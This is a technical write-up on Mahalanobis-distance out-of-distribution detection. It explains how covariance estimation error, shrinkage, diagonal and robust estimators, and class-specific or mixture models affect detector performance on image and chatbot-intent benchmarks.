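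Rippel and colleagues had this problem with the manufactured items. They used the chi-squared distribution to choose a threshold that should have flagged 0.3% of flawless images, but it flagged 99.8% of those in the test set. After they enlarged the training set with altered copies of the images, the rate fell to 13.5% for that network and was 44.7% for a larger one. The larger network's AUROC was 97.1%, so it ranked the images very well even though its threshold flagged far too many flawless ones. Non-Gaussian features may have contributed, but the improvement from a larger training set suggests that estimation error was a major cause.

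Developers can correct the threshold by setting it on ID inputs that they kept out of the covariance estimate. Benchmarks already do this when they compute FPR95 on test images, so the gap between training and test distances doesn't by itself worsen a published FPR95 or AUROC.

### How much detection gets worse

If Σ̂⁻¹ were too large by the same factor in every direction, all distances would grow proportionally and their ranking would not change, so a threshold set on held-out data would correct the error. But a noisy estimate can give some directions far more weight than others. This can change the ranking, which adjusting the threshold cannot correct.

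Suppose an OOD input comes from the same Gaussian, shifted by a vector of length 8. With the true covariance, the shift adds 8² = 64 to the mean squared distance. The squared distances of ID inputs have a standard deviation of √(2d), about 63, so the increase is 1.01 standard deviations. With the estimated covariance, the shift adds about 64 × 1.67 = 107, but the standard deviation grows to about 136 because it depends on the average of the squared weights, which a few very large weights dominate. The increase is then only 0.78 standard deviations.

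For large d and n, the average weight is 1/(1 − d/n) and the average squared weight is 1/(1 − d/n)³. Dividing the first by the square root of the second gives the fraction of the signal that survives:

√(1 − d/n).

Wang and Jiang (2017) derive the same factor in *On the dimension effect of regularized linear discriminant analysis* for classifying points into two Gaussian classes with known means. There, the factor shrinks the effective distance between the classes. A detector needs about ten samples per feature to keep 95% of the signal.

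The table applies these formulas to 2,000 features and a shift of 8. The AUROC values treat the distances as approximately normal.

| Training samples | Mean squared distance of new ID points | Standard deviation | Shift in standard deviations | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,500 | 10,044 | 712 | 0.45 | 62% |
| 5,000 | 3,336 | 136 | 0.78 | 71% |
| 20,000 | 2,223 | 74 | 0.96 | 75% |
| 50,000 | 2,083 | 67 | 0.99 | 75% |
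| Unlimited | 2,000 | 63 | 1.01 | 76% |

Even with unlimited data, the AUROC is only 76%, because a shift of 8 is small compared with the random variation of 2,000 features. This is five points higher than with 5,000 samples.

### The 2022 simulations

Maciejewski, Walkowiak and Szyc (2022), in *Out-of-distribution Detection in High-dimensional Data Using Mahalanobis Distance*, simulated this setting by drawing n training points and n test points from one standard Gaussian, fitting the mean and covariance to the training points, and comparing the distances. The gap between training and test distances widened as they added dimensions with n fixed at 5,000, and narrowed as they added samples with the dimension fixed. Using the minimum covariance determinant, an estimator that resists outliers by using only the most compact subset of the data, made the gap wider, even with more than five samples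 per dimension. That makes sense for clean Gaussian data, where leaving out points only reduces the sample.

For 2,000 dimensions, they then added OOD points at a shift of 8. With 5,000 training samples, they concluded that the detector could not tell the OOD points from the ID test points, and with 50,000 the separation improved. They measured it with Welch's t statistic, the difference between two group means divided by its standard error, which rose from 39 to 154. Most of that rise comes from the larger test set, because the simulation with 50,000 training samples also had ten times as many test points, which alone multiplies t by about 3.2. The remaining factor of about 1.25 is in line with the table's rise from 0.78 to 0.99 standard deviations. The simulation confirms the theory, but the estimation error at n = 5,000 is only a modest part of why near-OOD points are hard to detect.

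The t statistic comparing training and test points fell from 708 to 204 despite the larger groups, so the gap itself shrank a lot. At a shift of 32, the estimation error no longer mattered. This matches the formulas, under which such a shift is more than 12 standard deviations even with 5,000 samples.

Maciejewski and colleagues also give the unsquared distance beyond which OOD points become recognizable, which is about 62 with 5,000 samples and 50 with 20,000. Much of this difference is a change of scale, because all distances shrink as the estimate improves. The two limits correspond to actual shifts of roughly 17 and 16.

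Another simulation shows how much the covariance helps when the features are correlated. It used 20,000 samples and a shift of 8, with a correlation of 0.5 among 1,000 of the 2,000 ID features and no correlation among the OOD features. The correlation raised the t statistic between OOD and ID test points from 95 to 1,278. It halves the ID variance in 999 directions, and the OOD points, which still have a variance of 1 there, stand out in all of them. A detector that used only the variance of each feature would miss this difference, because those variances are the same in both groups. When the features are uncorrelated and have equal variance, estimating the correlations adds only noise, and Wang and Jiang show that a classifier that ignores correlations does better.

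### As many samples as features

Maciejewski and colleagues also simulated two ID classes using the pooled covariance. With 2,000 features and 1,000 training points per class, the AUROC was about 50%, no better than chance. With 10,000 points per class, performance recovered.

The pooled sample had 2,000 points in 2,000 dimensions, which is almost exactly the worst sample size. The covariance estimate has rank at most 1,998, so at least two directions have no estimated variance, and many others have so little that the inverses of their variances dominate the Mahalanobis distance. A far smaller sample can work better with a pseudoinverse, because the non-zero eigenvalues of its covariance are well above zero. If Σ is the identity, the OOD shift has a random direction, and the error in the class means is small, the fraction of the signal that survives is about √(q(1 − q)), where q is the rank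 divided by d. This fraction rises to one half when the rank is half of d, falls almost to zero as the rank approaches d, and recovers once n is well above d.

Statisticians call this the peaking phenomenon, after the peak in error near n = d. *On the Peaking Phenomenon of the Lasso in Model Selection* (2009) describes the pseudoinverse as a particularly bad estimate at that point. *The Peaking Phenomenon in Semi-supervised Learning* (2016) recounts Raudys and Duin's explanation for a related classifier, that the smallest eigenvalues are hard to estimate but strongly affect the pseudoinverse. Collecting more data could therefore make the detector worse before it improves.

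The 2022 simulation also included the local outlier factor, which compares how densely the training points surround an input with how densely they surround its neighbours. Its AUROC stayed above 80% at both sample sizes. Under the set-up as described, it should reach only about 76%, because when the direction of the shift is unknown, only the distance from the centre of a round Gaussian cloud is informative. The collapse of the Mahalanobis detector at n = d agrees with theory, but the margin between the two methods is less certain.

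### What pooling gains

Ahuja and colleagues point out that pooling can make the covariance matrix invertible when the class-specific ones are not, because it supplies more samples. Linderman, Chen and Linderman (2025), in *A Bayesian Nonparametric Perspective on Mahalanobis Distance for Out of Distribution Detection*, also credit the shared covariance with preventing overfitting, although they later relax the assumption that all classes share one.

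For a pooled covariance with N training inputs in each class, the expected squared distance of a new ID input from its own class mean is

d · n(1 + 1/N) / (n − C − d − 1).

For ImageNet and a network with 1,024 features, a shared covariance matrix gives new images a mean squared Mahalanobis distance of about 1,027, compared with 1,024 for training images. If each class had its own matrix, estimated from 1,200 images, the mean for new images would be about 7,070, and only 38% of the signal would remain. For a network with 2,048 features, the class-specific matrices would be singular.

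Pooling doesn't reduce the error in the class means, since each mean is still estimated from N examples. This error is small unless N is tiny. With five examples per class, it makes distances 20% larger.

The pooled estimate on ImageNet has over a thousand images per feature, so estimation error can hardly explain the failures that Müller and Hein found there, which come from the model itself.

### Four distances on CIFAR

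Maciejewski and colleagues also compared four distances on real features:

- the Mahalanobis distance with a separate covariance for each class,
- the Mahalanobis distance with the pooled covariance,
- a diagonal version that uses each class's feature variances but ignores correlations,
- the plain Euclidean distance to the class mean.

They trained a ResNet-101 with 2,048 features on CIFAR-10 and a DenseNet-169 with 1,664 features on CIFAR-100. They first compared the distances of training and test images from the same class. Averaged over the CIFAR-10 classes, the t statistic for the difference was 40.1 with class-specific covariances, 8.8 with the pooled covariance, 8.7 with the diagonal version and 8.9 with the Euclidean distance. Pooling therefore removes most of the gap. The rest probably has little to do with covariance, since the gap is about the same with the Euclidean distance,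 which doesn't use covariance. More likely, the network fits its training images more tightly than new ones.

The next table gives the FPR95 of each distance.

| Training data | OOD set | Class-specific | Pooled | Diagonal | Euclidean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Noise | 0.0% | 0.0% | 54.1% | 2.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 58.7% | 46.2% | 86.5% | 45.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 62.4% | 75.9% | 64.3% | 58.4% |
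| CIFAR-100 | Noise | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| CIFAR-100 | SVHN | 80.6% | 70.9% | 62.7% | 87.8% |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 89.9% | 92.0% | 90.7% | 84.5% |

No distance is best in every comparison. The diagonal version is the best at telling house numbers from CIFAR-100 images but by far the worst at telling house numbers from CIFAR-10 images. The Euclidean distance has the lowest FPR95 for telling either CIFAR set from the other, but the highest for house numbers against CIFAR-100. These rankings come from only one network per training set, so they may not hold for other networks.

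On CIFAR-10, each class has 5,000 images for 2,048 features, so a class-specific covariance should keep about 77% of the signal, while the pooled covariance, estimated from 50,000 images, should keep 98%. If the features were Gaussian with a shared covariance, the pooled distance would do better than the class-specific one on every OOD set that isn't trivially easy. It does better on house numbers, but on CIFAR-100 images it has the highest FPR95 of the four distances. When CIFAR-100 is the in-distribution set, each class has only 500 images and its covariance matrix is singular, yet the class-specific distance still does slightly better than the pooled one against CIFAR-10 images. Pooling nearly eliminates the estimation error in these experiments, so its poor results on the near-OOD sets must come mainly from the shared-covariance Gaussian model fitting the features poorly.

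## Shrinkage and simpler covariance estimates

With too few training samples, some estimated variances are far too low and others are zero. A developer with only five examples of each request can't simply collect more data, but can change how the detector estimates the covariance. Shrinkage mixes the noisy matrix with a simpler one. A diagonal estimate ignores the correlations, which leaves far fewer numbers to estimate. Both methods keep the same distance formula and change only Σ̂.

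### Mixing in a multiple of the identity

The usual shrinkage estimate is

Σ_α = (1 − α) Σ̂ + α (tr Σ̂ / d) I,

where I is the identity matrix and α is a number between 0 and 1. The factor tr Σ̂ / d is the average eigenvalue of Σ̂, written λ̄ below. The simpler matrix therefore has the same total variance as Σ̂ but spreads it evenly over all directions. Mixing it in leaves the eigenvectors unchanged and moves every eigenvalue towards the average:

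λᵢ becomes (1 − α) λᵢ + α λ̄.

Unless all the eigenvalues are zero, any α above zero makes the matrix invertible, because a zero eigenvalue becomes αλ̄.

In the chatbot example, 60 requests in 12 classes span 48 of 768 dimensions. Suppose again that the true variance is 1 in every direction. If we divide by n − C = 48 instead of n = 60, to allow for the estimated class means, the 48 non-zero eigenvalues average 16. For simplicity, let each of them be 16, so that λ̄ is 1. Shrinkage with α = 0.1 changes them to 0.9 × 16 + 0.1 = 14.5 and changes the 720 zero eigenvalues to 0.1.

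A deviation of 1 now adds 0.07 to the squared distance if it lies in a direction that the training data span, and 10 if it lies in any other direction. Ignoring error in the class means, a typical new ID input gets about 3 from the 48 spanned directions together and 7,200 from the rest, so nearly its whole score comes from directions in which the training data never varied.

| α | Variance, 48 spanned directions | Variance, 720 other directions | Ratio |
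|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 15.85 | 0.01 | 1,585 |
| 0.1 | 14.5 | 0.1 | 145 |
| 0.5 | 8.5 | 0.5 | 17 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The pseudoinverse, by contrast, gives the 720 directions no weight. As α falls towards zero, these directions dominate more, so the shrinkage detector does not approach the pseudoinverse one, and at exactly zero the inverse no longer exists. Even a little shrinkage therefore produces a very different detector from the pseudoinverse. In this example, a random shift of length 12 raises the squared distance by about 3.0 standard deviations of the ID score with α = 0.1, compared with 0.7 for the pseudoinverse and 3.7 for the true mean and covariance.

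The example favors shrinkage because the true variances are all equal, as the identity matrix assumes. In a real network the variances differ, but shrinkage still weights all the unspanned directions equally.

Shrinkage also doesn't make the distances match the chi-squared distribution, which predicts a mean squared distance of 768. Here the training points average about 42, and new ID inputs average about 8,600 when the error in the class means is included. A threshold based on the training distances or the chi-squared distribution would reject every new ID input, so the threshold still has to come from held-out data.

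### How Ledoit and Wolf choose α

The best-known rule for setting α comes from Ledoit and Wolf (2004), in *A well-conditioned estimator for large-dimensional covariance matrices*. They look for the mixture with the smallest expected squared error, E‖Σ_α − Σ‖², where ‖A‖² is the sum of the squared entries of A divided by d. Two quantities determine the answer:

- b² = E‖Σ̂ − Σ‖², the sampling error of the raw estimate,
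- a² = ‖Σ − λ̄I‖², the variance of the true eigenvalues around their mean, with λ̄ here the true average.

The raw estimate is right on average but noisy, while the multiple of the identity has no noise but is wrong by a fixed amount. The expected squared error of the mixture is

(1 − α)² b² + α² a²,

and setting its derivative to zero gives

α = b² / (a² + b²).

For roughly Gaussian features, b² is about λ̄²d/n. Suppose d = 768, λ̄ = 1 and the true eigenvalues have a variance of 12.8. With 60 samples, b² is also about 12.8, so the best α is one half. With 30,000 samples, b² is about 0.026 and the best α is 0.002, so the correction automatically weakens as the sample size grows.

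In practice, a² and b² are unknown, but both can be estimated from the training data. Σ̂ is the average of n matrices δᵢδᵢᵀ, where δᵢ is the deviation of training point i from the mean. The spread of these matrices gives an estimate of b², just as the spread of a sample indicates the uncertainty of its mean. The variance of the eigenvalues of Σ̂ estimates a² + b² rather than a² alone, because sampling error spreads the eigenvalues further apart. Ledoit and Wolf prove that using these estimates instead of the true values does not increase the expected error in the limit where n and d grow together.

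The proof doesn't require Gaussian data, but it does require bounded eighth moments, which very heavy tails can violate. Varying norms also increase the sampling error. The more general approximation is

b² ≈ (d/n)(λ̄² + θ²),

where θ² is the variance of ‖δᵢ‖²/d. It is close to zero for Gaussian features whose variance is spread over many directions. In the earlier example where half the classes had covariance 0.5Σ and half had 1.5Σ, θ² would be about 0.25λ̄², which raises b² by a quarter. Norm variation is therefore a source of estimation error as well as misfit, and the rule responds to it by shrinking more.

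### Why the most accurate covariance may not detect best

The squared error measures how close Σ_α is to Σ, but the detector uses the inverse of Σ_α. Estimating a variance of 10 as 10.1 gives the same squared error as estimating a variance of 0.2 as 0.1. In the inverse, the first error lowers the weight of its direction by about 1%, while the second doubles the weight of its direction.

The best weights also depend on the OOD inputs, which is a more basic difficulty. If we know the variances of the two-dimensional class exactly (4 and 0.25), the standard deviation of its members' squared distances is 2 for Mahalanobis distance and about 5.7 for Euclidean distance. The table shows how much a shift raises each squared distance, in standard deviations of that distance.

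| OOD shift | Mahalanobis | Euclidean (α = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 4 units horizontally | 2.0 | 2.8 |
| 1 unit vertically | 2.0 | 0.2 |

Even when the covariance is known exactly, full shrinkage detects OOD inputs better than no shrinkage if they differ from in-distribution data along the high-variance direction, but it is nearly useless if they differ along the low-variance direction.

Balachandran (2026), in *Decodable but Not Detectable*, measured the effect by varying α from 0 to 1 in a Mahalanobis detector. The detector's inputs were 77 measurements of how a network's features respond when some of its internal components are switched off, rather than ordinary features. The AUROC figures below are for a classifier trained on film reviews, and both rows use the same ID data.

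| OOD text | α = 0 | α = 0.1 | α = 0.5 | α = 1 | Ledoit–Wolf |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newsgroup posts | 86.8% | 86.5% | 87.3% | 90.8% | 86.8% |
| Sentence pairs (MNLI) | 83.8% | 83.2% | 82.5% | 80.8% | 83.7% |

Detection works best with as much shrinkage as possible on the newsgroup posts and with none on the sentence pairs. Ledoit and Wolf's rule calculates α from the ID data alone, so it gives the same α for both. That α was nearly ideal for the sentence pairs but fell 4 points short of the best result on the newsgroup posts.

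Balachandran attributes the benefit of shrinkage to the directions in which the OOD shift lies. In the four settings examined, the 10% of directions with the highest variance contained 86–94% of the squared shift. The 10% with the lowest variance contained at most 0.5% of it but contributed 9–27% of the separation between the ID and OOD means in Mahalanobis distance, because dividing by a tiny variance magnifies everything in those directions, including estimation noise.

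Ordinary image features show the same dependence on the OOD data. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) used OOD images to choose a small set of directions for the Mahalanobis distance on four ImageNet networks, which raised the AUROC by more than 10 points on average. On one of the ViTs, however, directions chosen for one OOD set made the detector worse on others. They conclude that no method can identify the useful directions from ID data alone. A better covariance estimate removes one source of error, but it can't identify those directions either.

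### Keeping only the diagonal

A diagonal estimate keeps the variance of each feature and sets all correlations to zero. For 768 features, that leaves 768 numbers to estimate instead of 295,296. The matrix is invertible as long as every feature varies in the training data, so five examples per class are usually enough.

With a diagonal covariance estimate, the detector can no longer detect unusual combinations of features. Suppose two features each have a variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.9, so they nearly always rise and fall together. A deviation of +1 in both is ordinary, while +1 in one and −1 in the other is very unusual. The full covariance gives squared distances of about 1.05 and 20 for these two cases, while the diagonal estimate gives 2 for both.

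The diagonal estimate also depends on the coordinate system, because rotating the features changes which correlations it discards and therefore changes the distances. Shrinking towards the identity gives the same distances however the features are rotated. There is usually no reason to expect a network's features to be uncorrelated, and Ledoit and Wolf warn that imposing such a structure without prior knowledge can produce an estimate very different from the true covariance.

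Shrinkage can reduce the correlations between features without erasing them. If one first rescales every feature to unit variance, as Balachandran did, then α = 0 gives the full covariance, α = 1 gives the diagonal estimate, and values in between give a compromise between the two.

### Five examples per intent

Talur and colleagues compared these estimates on recognizing unfamiliar chatbot requests. They fine-tuned RoBERTa, a language model with 768 features, on five or ten examples of each intent (the kind of request a user makes). They repeated every experiment 20 times, each time with a new random sample.

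The four datasets differ mainly in their number of intents. ROSTD has 12, its coarse version has three, and CLINC150 has 150. SNIPS has seven, of which two random ones served as OOD in each run. The shrinkage weight was α = 0.1 throughout, so it was not tuned on OOD data. The table gives the mean AUROC.

| Dataset | Points for the covariance | Pseudoinverse | Diagonal | Shrinkage | Ledoit–Wolf | Energy score |
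|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROSTD coarse, 5 examples | 15 | 71.4% | 94.8% | 94.9% | 94.9% | 93.4% |
| SNIPS, 5 examples | 25 | 76.6% | 90.5% | 90.2% | 90.2% | 88.9% |
| ROSTD, 5 examples | 60 | 85.1% | 93.9% | 94.4% | 94.3% | 93.9% |
| CLINC150, 5 examples | 750 | 94.3% | 94.4% | 94.8% | 94.8% | 95.0% |
| ROSTD coarse, 10 examples | 30 | 87.2% | 96.0% | 96.5% | 96.5% | 95.4% |
| SNIPS, 10 examples | 50 | 85.3% | 90.6% | 90.7% | 90.7% | 89.8% |
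| ROSTD, 10 examples | 120 | 94.4% | 96.8% | 97.4% | 97.3% | 97.0% |
| CLINC150, 10 examples | 1,500 | 96.1% | 95.7% | 96.1% | 96.0% | 96.0% |

With five examples per intent, replacing the pseudoinverse improves the AUROC by 9 to 24 points on the three datasets with few intents. It also makes the detector less dependent on which examples the developer has. On SNIPS, the standard deviation across the 20 runs falls from 9.5 to 3.3 points.

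The choice of replacement hardly matters. In the five-example runs, the diagonal estimate, the fixed α and Ledoit and Wolf's rule differ by about half a point or less, far less than the variation between runs. With so few examples, the estimated correlations are apparently too noisy to help much. Still, the diagonal estimate performs slightly worse than shrinkage in every comparison except SNIPS with five examples.

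The gains from shrinkage look much smaller when compared with other detectors. The energy score, which doesn't use a covariance, gets 93.9% on ROSTD with five examples. Shrinkage moves the Mahalanobis distance from far behind this baseline to roughly level with it or slightly ahead.

The comparison mentioned earlier used a network trained on five ROSTD examples per intent. Computing the covariance from about 30,000 points instead of 60 raised the AUROC from 85.0% to 98.9% and lowered the FPR95 from 75.4% to 4.9%. Most of the improvement came with the first 400 points. A network trained on the full dataset reached an AUROC of 99.8%, so the small training set did little damage to the features themselves.

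Shrinkage recovers about two-thirds of that improvement in AUROC without any extra data. It can prevent the problems caused by the zero eigenvalues, but it can't estimate the features' true variance in the directions where the 60 points don't vary.

Shrinkage loses its advantage over the pseudoinverse on CLINC150 with ten examples per intent, where both reach 96.1%. The covariance estimate then uses 1,500 points, twice the number of features. Talur and colleagues also trained on subsets of CLINC150's intents. Shrinkage was far ahead with few intents but lost its lead as they added more, because adding intents also added data.

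The result with 750 data points is more surprising, because the peaking effect should make the pseudoinverse nearly useless in 768 dimensions, yet it trails shrinkage by only half a point. These features evidently don't satisfy the assumptions behind that prediction. One difference is that the paper's covariance formula subtracts a single overall mean instead of each class's mean, so the matrix also includes the differences between intents.

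### Industrial defects and later uses

Rippel and colleagues were already using Ledoit and Wolf's shrinkage rule in 2020, in a Mahalanobis detector for defects in manufactured items. Correlations between features mattered a great deal in their comparison. On the best layer, which has 272 features, the shrunk full covariance had an AUROC of 96.7%, compared with 85.1% for the diagonal estimate, which ignores correlations, and 82.9% for the Euclidean distance.

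The layer has about an eighth as many correlations to estimate as RoBERTa's features, which makes the full matrix less noisy. The defects also show up in low-variance directions, and about 16 directions that together held 0.01% of the variance were enough to reach an AUROC of 89.6%. The average variance in those directions is less than 0.2% of λ̄, so a fixed α of 0.1 would reduce their weight nearly 60-fold. A shrinkage weight that works well for a chatbot could therefore make defect detection on a production line noticeably worse.

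The chi-squared threshold that failed in their experiments also relied on a shrunk covariance, so shrinkage did not rescue it.

Later detectors routinely use Ledoit–Wolf shrinkage. *SSD* (2021) applies it to the covariance of OOD features when only one or five examples from each OOD class are available, which is too few for an ordinary estimate. *MM++* (2026) normalizes features from several layers and shrinks each layer's shared covariance, because a wide layer can have far more features than there are samples per class.

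### Estimators that resist outliers

In statistics, a robust estimator is usually one that a few extreme points can't distort. Shrinkage offers little such protection, although Talur and colleagues call both it and the diagonal estimate "robust". Every training point still counts equally in Σ̂, and an extreme point inflates both Σ̂ and the average eigenvalue λ̄.

The minimum covariance determinant is a statistically robust estimator. It looks for the subset of a given size, say 60% of the points, whose covariance matrix has the smallest determinant. The determinant measures the volume of the points' spread, so this is the most compact subset. A common search starts from a random subset, computes its mean and covariance, measures every point's Mahalanobis distance and keeps the closest 60%. It repeats these steps until the subset stops changing. Distant outliers drop out and no longer affect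 the estimate.

This approach makes a shortage of data worse, which is why it widened the gap between training and test distances in the simulations of Maciejewski and colleagues. With 1,000 features and 5,000 samples, a new ID point has a mean squared distance of about 1,251 under the ordinary estimate. If the covariance were estimated from only 3,000 random samples, the mean would be about 1,502. Choosing the most compact subset adds more error, because those points look tightly grouped partly by chance. With 60 points in 768 dimensions, every subset's covariance matrix has a determinant of zero, so the method can't run.

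The simulated data contained no outliers, so the experiment could show the drawbacks of protecting against them but not the benefit. The benefit is also doubtful with real features. If heavy tails come from ordinary training images with unusually long feature vectors, discarding those images makes the fitted distribution too narrow, and the detector will reject similar images later. Dividing each feature vector by its norm, as Müller and Hein do, keeps such images in the estimate.

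### Adjusting the covariance for each input

Guo, Wang and colleagues (2025) also address outliers in *Improving Out-of-Distribution Detection via Dynamic Covariance Calibration*, but do not remove them. They are concerned that outliers inflate the variance in some directions, causing the detector to miss OOD inputs there. In the two-dimensional class, suppose that 1% of the training points lie 10 units above or below the mean. The vertical variance rises from 0.25 to about 1.25, and the squared Mahalanobis distance of a point 2 units above the mean drops from 16 to 3.2.

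Their detector changes the covariance for every new input:

1. Normalize the feature vectors to length 1 and compute the class means and the shared covariance Σ.
2. Take the eigenvectors of Σ with the smallest eigenvalues. The space they span is the residual space.
3. Project the new input z onto the residual space, which gives z_r.
4. Replace Σ with Σ − z_r z_rᵀ and measure the distance to each class mean as usual.

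The subtraction is meant to make the detector more sensitive in the input's own direction by reducing the variance there. Restricting it to the residual space keeps it from altering the directions that carry most of the within-class variation.

The algebra does not match this description. With δ = z − μ and p = z_rᵀΣ⁻¹z_r, the adjusted squared distance is

δᵀΣ⁻¹δ − (δᵀΣ⁻¹z_r)² / (p − 1).

If p is below 1, the adjustment increases the distance, as intended. But Guo and colleagues find that p is far above 1 in practice, and they rely on this to keep the distance positive. When p is above 1, the subtraction removes more variance than there is, so Σ − z_r z_rᵀ is no longer a valid covariance matrix, and the adjustment reduces the distance.

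The adjusted score depends on the direction of the residual part but hardly at all on its length, as a numerical example shows. Let p = 400 and z_rᵀΣ⁻¹μ = 100, and let the rest of the deviation, μ − (z − z_r), have a squared Mahalanobis length of 300. The ordinary squared distance is 400 − 2 × 100 + 300 = 500, and δᵀΣ⁻¹z_r is 400 − 100 = 300, so the adjusted squared distance is 500 − 300²/399 ≈ 274. If z_r were twice as long, the ordinary squared distance would be 1,500, but the adjusted one would still be about 274. The adjustment therefore looks more like a second normalization, confined to the residual space, than a correction for outliers.

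On ImageNet, the mean FPR95 over four networks and six OOD sets was 49.7%, compared with 58.4% for the plain Mahalanobis distance on raw features. Most of the difference comes from a ResNet-50, whose FPR95 fell from 80.6% to 51.8%. The ViT's barely changed, from 27.1% to 26.9%. On near-OOD tests with a ResNet-18 and the CIFAR datasets, the adjustment lowered the mean FPR95 from 73.3% to 62.5% for the plain distance and from 50.0% to 44.9% for the relative one.

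Guo and colleagues also added the method's parts step by step, starting from normalized features and a covariance that includes the differences between classes. The figures are FPR95 values.

| Network | Normalized baseline | With adjustment | And within-class covariance | And restricted to the residual space |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet, CIFAR-10 | 18.9% | 17.5% | 16.4% | 14.6% |
| DenseNet, CIFAR-100 | 35.8% | 36.6% | 30.2% | 30.0% |
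| ViT, ImageNet | 33.2% | 32.3% | 27.1% | 26.9% |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 60.4% | 61.8% | 60.5% | 51.8% |

The adjustment alone has little effect. On the ViT and the CIFAR-100 network, nearly all of the gain comes from subtracting each class's mean before computing the covariance, which the ordinary Mahalanobis detector already does. Restricting the adjustment to the residual space makes a large difference only on the ResNet-50. The comparison omits Mahalanobis++, which uses normalized features and the within-class covariance without the adjustment, so the table can't show how much the adjustment improves on normalization.

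## Class-specific covariances and Gaussian mixtures

Shrinkage and robust estimators can improve the covariance estimate, but a detector that uses the same matrix for every class still depends on Assumption II. A richer density model can drop that assumption by using a separate covariance for each class. It can also drop Assumption I, that each class is Gaussian, by modeling a class as a mixture of several Gaussians.

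### One covariance per class

Let Σₖ be the covariance of class k and πₖ its share of the training data. Taking the logarithm of πₖ times the class's Gaussian density, multiplying by −2 and dropping the constant gives

Qₖ(z) = (z − μₖ)ᵀ Σₖ⁻¹ (z − μₖ) + log det Σₖ − 2 log πₖ.

A low Qₖ means that z fits class k well. Quadratic discriminant analysis (QDA) picks the class with the lowest Qₖ. A detector can use either minus the lowest Qₖ or the logarithm of the weighted sum of the class densities as its score. The two scores rank inputs almost identically when one class fits much better than the others.

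With class-specific covariances, the score includes the log-determinant, which cancels under a shared covariance. The class weights πₖ, which cancel when the classes are equally common, matter much less. If one class has 100 times as many training images as another, their values of 2 log πₖ differ by about 9, while squared distances in 1,024 dimensions are around 1,000.

Suppose two equally common classes lie on a line, a narrow one with mean 0 and variance 1 and a wide one with mean 20 and variance 9. The pooled variance is 5, so a point 4 units from either mean has a squared distance of 16/5 = 3.2. With separate variances, a point 4 units from the narrow class's mean has a squared distance of 16, and almost no members of that class are that far out. The squared distance is only 1.8 for a point equally far from the wide class's mean, where many members are found at that distance or beyond.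 The table shows how far from each mean a detector accepts inputs when its threshold accepts 95% of ID inputs.

| Score | Around the narrow mean | Around the wide mean | Total length accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled variance | ±4.93 | ±4.93 | 19.7 |
| Separate variances, distance only | ±1.96 | ±5.88 | 15.7 |
| Separate variances with log-determinant | ±2.30 | ±5.28 | 15.2 |

With the pooled variance, the detector accepts points nearly five standard deviations from the narrow class's mean but rejects one in ten members of the wide class. Separate variances correct both errors. Adding the log-determinant makes the detector accept points in order of their density, which gives the accepted region the shortest total length. If unfamiliar inputs were equally likely to fall anywhere on the line, the detector would accept the fewest of them with this score.

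In high dimensions, the log-determinant can be as large as the distance. In the earlier example with 1,024 features, half the classes had covariance 0.5Σ and half had 1.5Σ. Their log-determinants differ from log det Σ by −710 and +415. Members of every class have a squared distance of about 1,024 under their own covariance, so Q is about 314 for the tight classes and 1,439 for the loose ones. Accepting 95% of ID inputs requires a threshold of about 1,497.

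The pooled detector accepted the unfamiliar input near a tight class. Under that class's own covariance, the input has a squared distance of 2,000. Its Q is 2,000 − 710 = 1,290, so the new detector accepts it too. The density model is now exactly right, but the threshold still comes from the loose classes. One remedy would be to use Q only to choose the best class, then compare the squared distance to that class with a threshold of about 1,098.

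### Several Gaussians per class

A class may consist of separate groups, such as boats in a harbor and boats at sea, or its features may lie along a curve. A Gaussian mixture describes such a class as a weighted sum of M Gaussians, called components:

p(z) = ∑ₘ wₘ N(z; μₘ, Σₘ), with the weights wₘ adding up to 1.

Here N is the Gaussian density with the given mean and covariance. A mixture easily fits the earlier example of points on the outline of an ellipse, where a single Gaussian peaks in the empty middle. Ahuja and colleagues show that ten components follow the outline closely.

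The class labels don't reveal which component a training input belongs to. The usual fitting procedure, expectation-maximization (EM), alternates between guessing the memberships and updating the components:

1. Choose starting means, covariances and weights, for example by clustering the class's features.
2. For each input zᵢ, compute the probability that it came from component m, which is rᵢₘ = wₘ N(zᵢ; μₘ, Σₘ) / p(zᵢ).
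3. Set each weight wₘ to the average of rᵢₘ over the inputs, and recompute each mean and covariance with input i counted in proportion to rᵢₘ.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the likelihood, the density that the model gives to the training data, stops rising.

Each round either raises the likelihood or leaves it unchanged, but the result depends on the starting point. In high dimensions, a component may have fewer points than dimensions. The determinant of its covariance matrix can then shrink to zero, and its density at those points can grow without limit. Because this can give a useless model an arbitrarily high likelihood, the procedure needs a lower limit on the variances.

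Ahuja and colleagues chose the number of components separately, using the Bayesian information criterion, which subtracts a penalty from the log-likelihood for every additional parameter. With one Gaussian per class, EM is unnecessary because each example's label identifies its Gaussian, so a single pass through the data is enough to fit the Gaussians.

### One center and several scales

Components can also share a center and differ only in scale, which produces heavy tails. Suppose 90% of a class has variance 0.5 and 10% has variance 5.5, both with mean zero. The total variance is 1, but deviations larger than 4 are about 140 times as common as in a Gaussian with variance 1. Feature norms that vary within a class have a similar effect.

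Allowing a continuous range of scales leads to the Student-t distribution. *A nonparametric two-sample test using a parametric integral probability metric* (2026) writes it as

x = μ + y / √(W/ν),

where y is Gaussian with mean zero and covariance Σ, and W is an independent chi-squared variable with ν degrees of freedom. A small W stretches the whole vector. The lower ν is, the heavier the tails.

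Zabolotnii (2026), in *Closed-form fractional radial links for elliptical Mahalanobis discriminant analysis*, gives the corresponding log-density. In the notation above and without the class weights, it becomes

Qₖ(z) = (ν + d) log(1 + Dₖ(z)/ν) + log det Σₖ,

where Dₖ is the squared distance computed with Σₖ. A Student-t model therefore replaces the squared distance with its logarithm, so extreme values count for less.

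With a shared Σ and ν, however, this change does not affect detection. The logarithm increases with the distance, so the ranking of inputs stays the same, and so do AUROC and FPR95. Heavy tails of this kind make the Gaussian a poor fit, but they don't require a change to the plain score, provided that the means and covariance are right.

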